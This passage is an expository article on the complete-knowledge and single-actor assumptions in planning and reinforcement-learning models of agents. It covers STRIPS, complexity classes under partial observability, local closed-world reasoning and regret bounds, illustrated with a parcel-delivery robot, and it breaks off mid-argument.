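# The assumptions of complete knowledge and a single actor in formal models of rational agents, and what it costs to relax them

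## The agent, its environment and the two assumptions

Formal models of rational agents are mathematical descriptions of something that chooses actions to reach a goal or to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy use them to work out which choice is best and how much computation it takes to find it. Many of these models make two simplifying assumptions. The first is complete knowledge, which the planning literature calls "omniscience". It means that the agent knows what situation it is in and how each of its actions will change that situation. The second is the single-actor assumption, or "sole cause of change", which means that nothing happens unless the agent makes it happen. Both assumptions are false for almost any robot outside a laboratory and for many inside one. Researchers still use them because they make the mathematics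 much easier.

### The loop of action and observation

The usual model consists of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that produces observations in response. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives an observation. It then chooses its next action based on everything it has observed so far.

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, as detailed as the model allows. The dynamics are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. If the same state and action always produce the same next state, the dynamics are deterministic and can be written as a function, s′ = δ(s, a). If the next state is partly random, the dynamics give each possible next state s′ a probability p(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities add up to 1 for every pair of state and action. A policy, often called a "strategy" in planning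 and game theory, is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes the simplest version of this setup, the state model, which has five components: a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a finite set of actions and a deterministic transition function δ. The model is fully observable when the system using it has complete knowledge of the states.

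The modeller chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the usual rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and battery therefore usually count as part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know a lot or a little about what lies beyond it.

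Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel. A door is 2 minutes away, and the recipient is 2 minutes beyond it. Another route avoids the door and takes 10 minutes. If the robot walks to the door and finds it shut, it has to walk back and take the other route, so the trip takes 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 minutes. The door is open on half the days, and it stays open or shut for the whole trip.

The state here consists of the robot's position and the door's. The dynamics are that walking moves the robot and a shut door stops it. "Go to the door, go through if it is open, otherwise come back and take the way round" is a policy, since the action it gives depends on what the robot observes on arrival. A robot that knows the door's state before it sets out doesn't need the "if" condition. It takes 4 minutes on days when the door is open and 10 on the others, for an average of 7. No robot in this building can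 have a lower average, because this one takes the shortest available route every day.

### Four assumptions of classical planning

Planning researchers write programs that work out a course of action before the agent starts to act, and they have been unusually explicit about their simplifications. By the early 1990s a typical list for "classical" planning had four entries:

- Atomic time: an action is indivisible and takes the world from one state to the next in a single jump. This excludes actions that overlap, actions that someone can interrupt halfway, and any question about what is true while an action is under way.
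- Deterministic effects: the state and the action together fix one next state. This excludes the toss of a coin, or a gripper that drops one parcel in twenty.
- Omniscience: the agent has complete knowledge of the initial state and of the nature of its own actions. This excludes a door that the robot has not yet seen, and a button whose function it would have to discover.
- Sole cause of change: the world changes only through the agent's own actions and otherwise stands still. This excludes the colleague who shuts the door, but also a door on a timer.

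The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* makes much the same assumptions when it restricts its chapter on classical planning to "fully observable, deterministic, static environments with single agents". This wording splits the last entry into two conditions, that the environment is static and that it has a single agent. The door on a timer violates the first condition even though no other agent is involved.

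Atomic time and deterministic effects are assumptions about a single action, while omniscience and sole cause of change are assumptions about everything around the agent. Modellers often keep the latter two after dropping determinism. *Classical STRIPS Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Fern, compares classical planning with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, an action can have several outcomes, each with its own probability, and the aim changes from achieving a goal condition to maximising expected reward over a lifetime. The agent still observes the state fully and is still the only source of change.

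The two assumptions are logically independent, so a model can drop either and keep the other. Suppose the door locks itself at six every evening and the robot has the timetable. The robot knows everything relevant, but it is not the only cause of change. If instead nobody ever touches the door and the robot has not yet seen its position, the robot lacks knowledge even though nothing else causes change. The philosopher John Pollock also singles out this pair in *Planning Agents*. He describes the traditional planner as starting with all the relevant knowledge it needs, in a world where nothing important happens except through its own actions. He calls the second assumption a corollary of the first, reasoning that the planner would lack knowledge of outside events. That follows only if "all the relevant knowledge" excludes knowledge of outside events, but it can include such knowledge, as it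 does for the robot with the timetable.

### Three blocks and a bare sequence

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, established these habits. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS* while they were still programming it. It was meant to plan for a robot, later known as Shakey, that pushed boxes between rooms. In their scheme, an action has a name, a precondition that says when the agent can perform it, and effects, which are a list of statements to add to the description of the world and a list of statements to delete. Anything on neither list stays the same, which avoids the "frame problem" of having to state everything an action doesn't change. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) wrote that the system assumed that only one action could occur at any time, that actions were effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changed except as a result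 of the planned actions. They added that most research on automatic planning used this framework for many years.

A standard small problem in the simplified version of STRIPS that textbooks use has three blocks and a table. Block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. Five statements describe this: on(A, Table), on(B, Table), on(C, A), clear(B) and clear(C), where "clear" means that nothing lies on top. Twelve such statements are possible with three blocks, and the other seven, including clear(A) and on(A, C), are not listed. Under the closed-world assumption, any unlisted statement is false, so the five statements specify the whole state.

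The convention is harmless when the blocks are in plain view, but less so for the parcel robot. If the description omits open(door), the planner treats the door as shut, even if nobody has checked.

The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One of the available actions moves C from A to the table. Its precondition is on(C, A) and clear(C); it adds on(C, Table) and clear(A), and it deletes on(C, A). Three actions of this kind reach the goal:

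| Action | Statements true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | on(A, Table), on(B, Table), on(C, A), clear(B), clear(C) |
| Move C from A to the table | on(A, Table), on(B, Table), on(C, Table), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C) |
| Move B from the table to C | on(A, Table), on(B, C), on(C, Table), clear(A), clear(B) |
| Move A from the table to B | on(A, B), on(B, C), on(C, Table), clear(A) |

The planner can fill in this whole table before the agent acts, because it knows the first row, each action has one outcome, and nobody else will touch the blocks. The agent would learn nothing new by observing along the way, so the plan is a sequence of actions with no "if" and no instruction to look. If each action could bring one of two observations, a ten-step policy would have to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories, rather than list ten actions.

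Fikes and Nilsson report that when Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had expected, because of faults in the robot's model of the world, its moving parts, or both. They therefore added an execution monitor. For each point in the plan, it computed a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true at that point for the remaining steps to succeed. (For the parcel robot in front of the door, the kernel would include that the door is open.) After every action, the monitor tested the goal, then the kernel before the last step, and so on backwards until it found one that was true. The robot continued from that point, so it skipped steps that had become unnecessary by chance and repeated steps that had failed. If no kernel was true, the system made a new plan.

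A plan with such a monitor attached is a policy again, because the robot's next action depends on what it observes. But the monitor relaxed the assumption of complete knowledge only partly. It treated every sensor reading as correct, and when it could not determine whether a statement was true, it never sent the robot to gather more data.

### The agent's knowledge and the modeller's

Much of the knowledge in a STRIPS problem comes from the person who described the actions. That person had to work out that moving C off A makes A clear, and put clear(A) on the add list; the program only looks it up. Pollock's main complaint is that the human operator reasons about consequences and builds the results into the descriptions because the artificial agent cannot do that reasoning itself. His example is feeding a cat. The cat gains a little weight from the meal, which no sensible person would list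 as an effect. But if the cat is balancing on a board that will collapse under the extra weight, the plan has to include reinforcing the board or moving the cat. Which effects belong on the list therefore depends on the problem. Pollock concludes that the operator generally has to know how the problem will be solved before he can describe the actions for it, which makes the planner superfluous.

This objection is overstated for the blocks example, because one small set of moves covers every arrangement and every goal, and whoever writes the set need not have solved any of the resulting problems. The objection has more force in more open-ended environments, and a household with a cat is fairly open-ended.

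In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the modeller writes down all the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and uses them to prove things about the learner, but the learner may start with none of them and have to find out by acting. The model therefore assumes that the environment has fixed dynamics, and it would be a further assumption that the agent knows them. The parcel robot example shows that these assumptions are separate. The modeller specifies that the door is open on half the days. The robot with the 7-minute average does not use this figure because it knows whether the door is open today. A robot that did not know would need the figure, or an estimate of it, to judge whether the door is worth trying.

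An agent's knowledge can be complete in four respects. First, the agent may know the current state, such as whether the door is open. If it doesn't, it has to work with a belief state, which is either the set of states it considers possible or a probability distribution over them. Second, it may know the dynamics, for instance that a push opens an unlocked door and does nothing to a locked one. Third, it may be unsure of the dynamics but still know the space of hypotheses, meaning that it gives the true rule positive probability. Learning theorists call this realizability. Fourth, it may know every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Such an agent would know the fastest route as soon as it had a map and a list of walking times.

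An agent can have some of these without the others. Anyone holding a Rubik's cube can inspect all of its faces and knows exactly what each turn does. Most people still cannot solve it, because they lack the computation that leads from the rules to the answer.

Complexity theory measures how much computation that takes. The worst-case complexity of a problem is the time or memory that an algorithm needs on the hardest instance of a given size n, and researchers sort problems into classes by how fast that need grows. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. EXP allows exponential time, 2 to the power of some polynomial in n, and NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXP allows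 doubly exponential time, in which the exponent is itself exponential. Each class contains the ones named before it, and a problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Undecidable problems are outside all these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is already PSPACE-complete with all four assumptions in force. Fifty yes-or-no statements can describe about 10¹⁵ states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long in the number of statements.

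## Knowing the current state

An agent that doesn't know which state it is in sometimes chooses an action that would have suited a different state. Its planner also has more to compute, because the plan has to work in every state the agent might be in. The parcel robot performs only slightly worse as a result, but the increase in computation is enormous, at least on the hardest problems.

### Observability and belief states

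Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, describes a state by a list of facts, each true or false. The agent observes every fact under full observability and none under no observability. Partial observability puts no restriction on which facts the agent observes, so it includes the other two as special cases.

An agent can know the current state without observing anything, as in the three-block example. Observations matter when the agent is unsure of the initial state or of what its actions have done.

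Such an agent keeps a belief state. If this is a set B of possible states, then after action a and observation o the new set is

B′ = {s′ : for some s in B, action a can lead from s to s′ and produce o}.

If the parcel robot can't see the door from its starting point, it starts with two possible states, door open and door shut. When it reaches the door and looks, it rules one out.

If the agent has probabilities, its belief state gives each state s a probability b(s), and Bayes's rule updates it:

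b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the observation. (The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.) Statisticians call this distribution a sufficient statistic. As *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains, an agent that has it can choose as well as one that remembers its whole history. A planner can therefore treat belief states as states, which makes the problem fully observable again, but over a much larger space.

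### What it costs not to see the door

The robot that knows the door's position before it sets out averages 7 minutes per trip. Suppose instead that the robot can see the door only when standing right in front of it. If it tries the door, the trip takes 4 minutes on half the days and 14 on the others, for an average of 9. If it goes round, the trip always takes 10. The robot should try the door, and its trip then takes 2 minutes longer on average than if it had known the door's position from the start.

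This choice depends on how often the door is open. If the door is open with probability p, trying it takes 4p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 10p minutes on average, which is faster than the way round if p is above 0.4. A robot that keeps only a set of possible states, without probabilities, can't make this comparison. It can compare worst cases, which are 14 minutes through the door and 10 the other way. If it chooses by worst case, it takes the way round and loses another minute on average.

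The 2 minutes are also the most that any information about the door can save on average. If the robot can ask a porter before it leaves and the question takes 1 minute, its average falls from 9 to 8. If the question takes 3 minutes, the robot shouldn't ask. A camera that reports the door's position correctly 80% of the time saves 1 minute on average. After the camera reports "open", trying the door takes 6 minutes on average. After it reports "shut", trying the door would take 12, so the robot goes round in 10. Each report comes half the time, so the overall average is 8.

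A robot that observed nothing, even at the door, would have to commit to one sequence of moves. No sequence can reach the recipient in under 10 minutes when the door is shut, so the robot's best option is the way round.

A belief state has to assign probabilities to whole states, because separate probabilities for each fact don't capture how the facts depend on each other. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) illustrates this with two cells that may each hold a hidden object. The same problem arises with two doors in a row on the short route. Suppose that in one building the doors are either both open or both shut, with equal probability, while in another exactly one is open, and either is equally likely. Each door is open half the time in both buildings, but the short route is clear half the time in the first building and never in the second.

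### From states to sets of states

Rintanen's question is whether a plan exists that is certain to reach the goal. "Certain" here means with probability 1, so a plan may include a loop such as "throw the die until it shows a six". The answer depends on whether the agent knows the current state and on whether the plan has to branch:

| | The plan is a fixed sequence | The plan branches on observations |
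|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the state | PSPACE-complete (one known initial state, deterministic actions) | EXP-complete (nondeterministic actions, full observability) |
| The agent may not know the state | EXPSPACE-complete (no observations) | 2-EXP-complete (nondeterministic actions, partial observability) |

Earlier researchers had settled three of these four cases. Rintanen settled the fourth, at the bottom right, and gave new proofs that connect it with the neighbouring cases.

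The upper and lower rows differ because there are far more sets of states than states. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, so ten facts give 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets. An agent that knows its state never needs to visit the same state twice, so its plan needs at most 2ⁿ steps. An agent that knows only a set of states it might be in may need a plan that passes through a vast number of these sets.

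Rintanen shows that some planning problems do force the planner to use all this room. The proof constructs planning problems that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape has exponentially many cells, far too many for each to have its own fact, so the planning problem tracks only one cell, and the agent doesn't know which. Each possible initial state corresponds to a different choice of cell. Because the plan has to succeed from every initial state, it has to treat every cell correctly. A plan that got cell 57 wrong, for example, would fail when cell 57 was the one being tracked. A handful of facts that the agent can't see are therefore enough to make the plan reproduce an exponentially large computation.

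Branching accounts for the difference between the left and right columns. To find a branching plan, a planner must determine whether there is an action such that, for every outcome, there is a next action such that, for every outcome of that action, there is another, and so on until the goal. Computer scientists call this switching between "there is" and "for every" alternation. With polynomial memory, a machine that can alternate solves exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves in exponential time. With exponential memory, it solves exactly those that an ordinary machine solves in doubly exponential time, which gives the entry at the bottom right.

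Nondeterminism is also the crudest way to represent outside interference. If a colleague sometimes shuts the door, the modeller can leave the colleague out and give the action "walk to the door" two outcomes, one with the door open on arrival and one with it shut. The model then omits how often the colleague shuts the door and why, and the planner must prepare for the worst every time. But this keeps the model simple, and it means that the right-hand column shows how much harder planning becomes when other causes can disturb the world, as well as when actions are unreliable.

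Planning without knowing the current state is easier when every action has a single outcome. If the agent is unsure of the initial state but has full observability, the problem stays in PSPACE, because the agent can look once and then follow the ordinary plan for the state it sees. With partial observability and deterministic actions, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete instead of 2-EXP-complete, because uncertainty can't grow. Observations split the initial set of states among the branches of the plan, and the belief states on all the branches together never contain more states than the agent started with. Once the parcel robot has seen that the door is open, it knows this for the rest of the trip. If a colleague can close the door unseen, the belief state grows from one state to two again, and the robot may have to look again.

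### When outcomes have probabilities

Rintanen's planner needs only the set of possible outcomes. In many problems, the goal is to maximize expected reward or to find a plan that succeeds with probability above some threshold, so the exact probabilities of the outcomes matter.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared decision processes with and without full observation. When the agent sees the state, finding the best policy is P-complete, so an algorithm can do it in polynomial time. When the agent sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With no observations it is NP-complete, where NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Having no observations makes the problem easier than having some because the solution is a single sequence of actions, rather than instructions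 for every history of observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent with polynomial time and memory probably cannot follow an optimal policy under partial observation, no matter how much preparation is done beforehand.

These classes look much lower than Rintanen's, with P instead of EXP under full observation and PSPACE instead of 2-EXP under partial observation. Most of the gap arises because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis measure the size of a problem by its number of states, while Rintanen measures it by the number of facts. Twenty facts describe about a million states, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is linear by the first measure and exponential by the second. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* draws the same distinction between explicit models, which list every state, and concise ones, which describe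 states by variables.

Rintanen also reports results by Mundhenk and colleagues from 2000, which fill the gap between the two. They use concise descriptions but limit the agent to an exponential number of steps:

| Observability | States listed one by one, finite number of steps | Concise description, exponentially many steps | Concise description, no limit on steps, certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
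| Full | P | EXP | EXP |
| None | NP | NEXP | EXPSPACE |
| Partial | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Each entry in the middle column is the exponential counterpart of the entry to its left, so the difference between those two columns comes only from the description. The right-hand column has higher entries in two rows because some plans for an agent with belief states are more than exponentially long.

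Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine correctly whether a planning problem with probabilities and partial observability has a plan that succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The same holds for policies that maximise total reward, discounted or not, and for average reward. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extending a result they first presented in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999).

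Their proof relies on an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, reads a word letter by letter, and moves at random with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. An agent with no observations works the same way, with its actions as the letters, its plan as the word, and its goal states as the accepting states. Nasu and Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. A longer word may always do slightly better, so there is no known length at which a search can safely stop.

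Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, shows how small such a problem can be. Seven states are enough, with a handful of letters and with every transition probability fixed in advance, so that only the starting distribution varies. He uses the Post Correspondence Problem, a classic undecidable puzzle. It gives a list of pairs of words and asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text on both sides. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking one after the other spells "aba" twice, so this puzzle has a solution. Rote encodes the letters as the digits 11 and 12 and reads the two texts v and w as decimal fractions 0.v and 0.w. He then builds matrices, one for each pair, whose product computes

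10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. This number is positive if the two texts are the same and negative if they differ. Further steps turn the matrices into genuine probabilities in such a way that a word passes the threshold of 1/7 exactly when it solves the puzzle.

Rote's seven-state problem would be trivial for an agent that could see its state, because it could act until it reached the goal state and then stop. The problem is hard only because the agent must decide when to stop without seeing which state it is in.

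For "aba" the number is about 10⁻¹⁴, a margin too small to matter in robotics. But the result does not depend on such small margins, because Madani and colleagues extend it from exact thresholds to approximation. Roughly, no algorithm can distinguish problems in which some plan almost always succeeds from those in which every plan almost always fails.

Discounting partly solves this problem. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 5% less with every step, all the rewards after step 200 add less than 0.001 to the total. A planner can ignore them and find the best value to within that error in a finite, though possibly enormous, computation. The exact question remains undecidable, because the true value may be closer to the threshold than any error the planner allows.

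Planning also becomes easier when the agent regularly learns the exact state. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study goals that concern an endless run, such as "from some point on, never enter the blocked corridor again". Whether a policy can achieve such a goal with probability 1 is undecidable in general, although the same question is decidable for reaching a goal state. They therefore require that, whatever the agent does, it almost surely learns the exact state again and again, as it would in a system with occasional resets that it can observe. For two classes of such problems, they give exact algorithms that track only which states are possible and ignore the probabilities. They conjecture that agents often learn the exact state in practice, but the wait can be long. In one of their examples, with n + 2 states, the agent needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps before it has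 any chance of learning which state it is in.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All these classes describe the hardest problems of each size, which a planner may never have to solve. The problems in the proofs are built to simulate computers. A building with ten doors has 1,024 combinations of open and shut, and so about 10³⁰⁸ sets of combinations, each a possible belief state. But there are far fewer belief states to consider if the robot starts out knowing nothing about the doors, looking at a door reveals its position with certainty, and nobody else touches them. For each door, the robot then knows that it is open, knows that it is shut, or doesn't know. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, belief states, which a laptop can list in well under a second.

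The results do rule out a planner that is fast on every problem with partial observability. Speed requires giving up something, such as generality, a guarantee of the best policy, or the ability to represent every kind of ignorance.

### Knowing where one's knowledge is complete

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) drops the assumption that the agent has complete knowledge of the current state. Under the closed-world assumption, an agent treats every unlisted fact as false, so it can be wrong about anything it hasn't checked. But if it treats every unlisted fact as unknown, it can never tell when it has looked enough. The paper's planner, XII, uses local closed-world knowledge, a record of the topics on which the agent's information is complete.

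They tested it on a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks by typing commands into a UNIX computer. The command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory. After running it on the directory /tex, the softbot records each file it found, along with a statement that the list is complete, written LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)). To determine whether a statement is true, XII first searches the stored facts. If the statement isn't there, XII checks whether it has complete information on that topic. If so, the statement is false, and otherwise its truth is unknown. Given a porter's complete list of locked doors, a parcel robot could similarly conclude that any door not on the list is unlocked, without checking it.

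Actions can also destroy this knowledge. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory, it no longer knows them all after it compresses one or moves in a file whose length it doesn't know. Moving a file out leaves its knowledge of the remaining files complete. XII tracks these effects while it plans, so that one step doesn't destroy information that a later step needs.

The measured effect was large. The problems were file searches and relocations, and the softbot kept what it had learned from one problem to the next:

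| Problems | Local closed-world knowledge | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 had a solution | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all with a solution | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Keeping the records added less than 15% to the time spent per plan. In one typical search, the softbot without them needlessly listed directories 16 times and checked its current directory 6 times, while the softbot with them made no redundant observations. On the first set of problems, the softbot without local closed-world knowledge failed to finish eight of the 22 within the 100-second limit for each, so most of its 966-second total came from attempts that ran out of time. Much of the gain probably came from the nine problems without a solution, where a softbot that knows it has seen everything can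 stop searching early. On the set where every problem had a solution, the time saving was about 40%.

XII stores single facts, each true, false or unknown, so it can't represent "exactly one of these two doors is open". It also assumes that its stored facts are correct and that no outside event makes them false. If another user adds a file to /tex after the softbot has listed the directory, the softbot will wrongly conclude that the file doesn't exist. Relaxing the assumption of complete knowledge in this way therefore makes the method depend more on the assumption of a single actor. Golden and colleagues mention that the softbot reduces the problem by giving its beliefs expiry dates and by recovering from errors, but they don't describe how.

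Later work improved the reasoning. The same three researchers returned to it in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997). In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas gave a method that includes the earlier one as a special case, draws every valid conclusion and runs in reasonable time. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* presents PSIPLAN, a representation that updates an agent's incomplete knowledge after each action in polynomial time, without going through the possible states one by one. It handles only deterministic actions.

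### Planners for partial observability today

A planner can also save effort by computing only the part of the policy it needs next. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling problems in which the agent has separate sensing actions. An offline solver builds the complete tree of "if" branches before the agent moves. An online replanner guesses the facts it doesn't know, makes a classical plan based on that guess, and follows the plan until an observation contradicts the guess, then plans again.

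In the parcel robot example, a replanner that guesses "open" never asks the porter, because if the door is open, asking only makes the plan a minute longer. The robot walks to the door, turns back if it has to, and averages 9 minutes. That matches the best policy without a porter, but asking would bring the average down to 8. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) objects that robots that replan with classical planners don't weigh possible outcomes against each other and have no reason to look for information.

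Planners that search over belief states can choose actions that gather information, because a belief state represents how much the agent has yet to learn. Exact updates are practical only for small problems, so these planners usually represent the belief state by a sample of possible states. They simulate many futures from these states and choose the action that does best on average. The results are approximate, but the planners don't have to list the whole state space, and the amount of computation depends on how many futures they simulate.

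Recent progress has come largely from running more simulations at once. This is harder than it sounds, because most planners alternate between estimating how good each action is and picking the best one so far, and parallel processes have to wait for each other in between. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, replaced the choice of the best action with a formula that a graphics processor can evaluate for thousands of cases together:

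V(b) = (1/η) log Σₐ exp(η Ψ(b, a)).

Here V(b) is the value of belief state b, and Ψ(b, a) is a preference for action a, which combines its expected reward with how often a reference policy would choose it. A larger η brings the result closer to the value of the best action. Suppose the parcel robot's rewards are −9 for trying the door and −10 for going round, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The formula then gives about −9.4 for η = 1 and −9.07 for η = 10, compared with the correct value of −9. The planner also adjusts the reference policy towards better actions as it runs.

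This planner, called VOPP, runs up to 60,000 simulated episodes in parallel. On three benchmark problems it was at least 20 times as efficient as HyP-DESPOT, the best earlier parallel planner, and on some it was more than 100 times as fast. This matters for a robot that has to decide within a second, but it changes little about the worst case. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so seven more facts would cancel a hundredfold speed-up for any method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of states.

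Graphics processors run threads in groups, and they slow down when threads in one group take different branches of a program, because they execute the branches one after another. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) points out that this happens often when the simulated environment reacts to the agent, as traffic does, and it uses ordinary processors to plan for self-driving cars.

Almost all these methods assume that a model of the dynamics is already available. VOPP needs a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward for any state and action. *Belief-State Engine* notes that four widely used planners all need either the transition and observation probabilities or a simulator of them. *VOiLA* (2026) combines VOPP with models learned from data, so its plans can be no more reliable than those models.

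## Knowing how the environment behaves

An agent can see everything around it and still not know what its actions will do. Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, use a river to distinguish this kind of ignorance from ignorance of the state. To an agent that has never been in water, the river is an unknown domain even when the water is clear, because the agent doesn't know what moving its limbs will do there. If the water is murky and the agent can see only two metres ahead, the river is also partially observable.

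A learner that is missing a fact about the state can draw the wrong conclusion about how the environment behaves. If a door has a hidden bolt, the same push opens it only on some days, and a robot may conclude that pushing works at random even though the dynamics are deterministic. Bolander and colleagues allow for this by letting their learner describe an action as nondeterministic for the time being, even when it knows that the environment is deterministic.

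A modeller can also treat an unknown rule as a hidden part of the state that never changes. A robot that doesn't know how often a door is open then has a belief state over the possible frequencies. Learning becomes planning under partial observability and takes as much computation. Unlike a planner that already knows the true environment, a learner has to explore. As Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that explores loses rewards it could have had and may enter a state it can't leave.

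### The robot that never tries the door

Suppose the parcel robot makes one delivery a day, and the door is open each day with a fixed probability p that the robot doesn't know. As before, trying the door takes 14 − 10p minutes on average, so it is worth trying only if p is above 0.4.

The robot starts with an estimate of 0.3 for p and each day takes the route with the lower expected time. It expects the door route to take 11 minutes, so it goes round. The way round doesn't pass the door, so the robot learns nothing about it and its estimate stays at 0.3. If p is actually 0.9, the robot takes 10 minutes every day when it could average 5.

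A robot that makes the opposite mistake will correct it. If it starts with an estimate of 0.9 when p is really 0.3, it will try the door, find it shut on most days, and lower its estimate until it switches to the way round. This is why many learning algorithms are designed to overestimate the value of anything they haven't tried.

The pessimistic robot could also have done better by thinking further ahead. Suppose its estimate of 0.3 comes from believing there is a 1/4 chance that the door is open on 90% of days and a 3/4 chance that it is open on 10% of days. Trying the door once takes 1 minute longer on average than going round. But there is a 30% chance that the robot finds the door open, which would raise its estimate to 0.7 and bring the expected time by the door down to 7 minutes, 3 minutes less than going round. One try therefore saves 0.9 minutes on average on each later day, which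 more than makes up for the extra minute after two days. A robot that was certain that p was exactly 0.3 would learn nothing useful from trying the door, so it should never try.

### What learning costs when mistakes can be undone

Learning theorists measure the loss from not knowing the dynamics as regret, the reward the best policy would have collected on average minus the reward the learner collected. The pessimistic robot's regret is 5 minutes a day, or 500 minutes after 100 days. Theorists call regret sublinear if it grows more slowly than time, in which case the average loss per day shrinks towards zero.

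Sample complexity counts a learner's mistakes instead of adding up the reward lost to them. In Leike's definition, a learner has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is worse than optimal by more than ε on at most C(ε, δ) steps.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds on regret for finite Markov decision processes. Their learner sees the current state and knows which states and actions exist, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities or the average rewards. There are S states with A actions in each, every reward is between 0 and 1, and the learner acts for T steps. The bounds also depend on the diameter D, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the fastest policy for that trip:

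D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under policy π].

Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic in the way described above. It uses its observations so far to work out a range of plausible values for every probability and reward. Among all the decision processes within these ranges, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. The learner collects the reward if its optimistic guess was right, and otherwise its observations narrow the ranges. In the parcel example, such a learner would assume the door is open as often as is plausible given its records, so it would keep trying until the records ruled out a p above 0.4.

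With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also showed that every algorithm has a decision process on which its expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T),

provided that S and A are at least 10 and that D and T are large enough. Both bounds grow with the square root of T, so a run four times as long doubles the regret and halves the average loss per step. S and A appear because the learner has to find out what each action does in each state. D appears because exploration can take the learner to a bad part of the environment, and it may then need up to D steps to get back. Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound is larger than the lower one by a factor of √(DS). Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*,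 present an algorithm, UCRL-V, whose regret they put at the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

These bounds are much more useful for seeing how difficulty grows than for predicting how long a robot will take. In a building with ten places, four possible moves in each and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's average loss per step is guaranteed to be below 0.1, with 95% probability, only after about 270 billion steps. A real robot would almost certainly learn its way around much sooner.

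The guarantee disappears when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the building has a staircase, and a robot that drives off the top step stays at the bottom for good. No policy leads from there back to the corridor, so the expected travel time, and therefore D, is infinite, and the upper bound allows any amount of regret. If the fastest way back up takes 1,000 steps on average, D is at least 1,000 and the bound applies again. The bound of Jaksch and colleagues requires only that each state be reachable from every other state under some policy. This is weaker than ergodicity in the sense they use, where every policy eventually reaches every state, but a staircase with no way back up violates both conditions.

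### Two buildings that look alike

A better algorithm couldn't solve the problem of permanent mistakes. Suppose the robot starts in a lobby with two one-way doors. One leads to the mail room, where it earns a reward of 1 a day from then on, and the other leads to a cellar, where it earns nothing. In building A the mail room is behind the left door, and in building B it is behind the right one. The argument has four premises:

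1. Until the robot goes through a door, it observes exactly the same things in both buildings.
2. A policy gives the same action, or the same probabilities of actions, whenever the history of observations is the same. The robot therefore goes left with the same probability q in both buildings.
3. The robot can't return to the lobby.
4. Going left is right in building A and wrong in building B.

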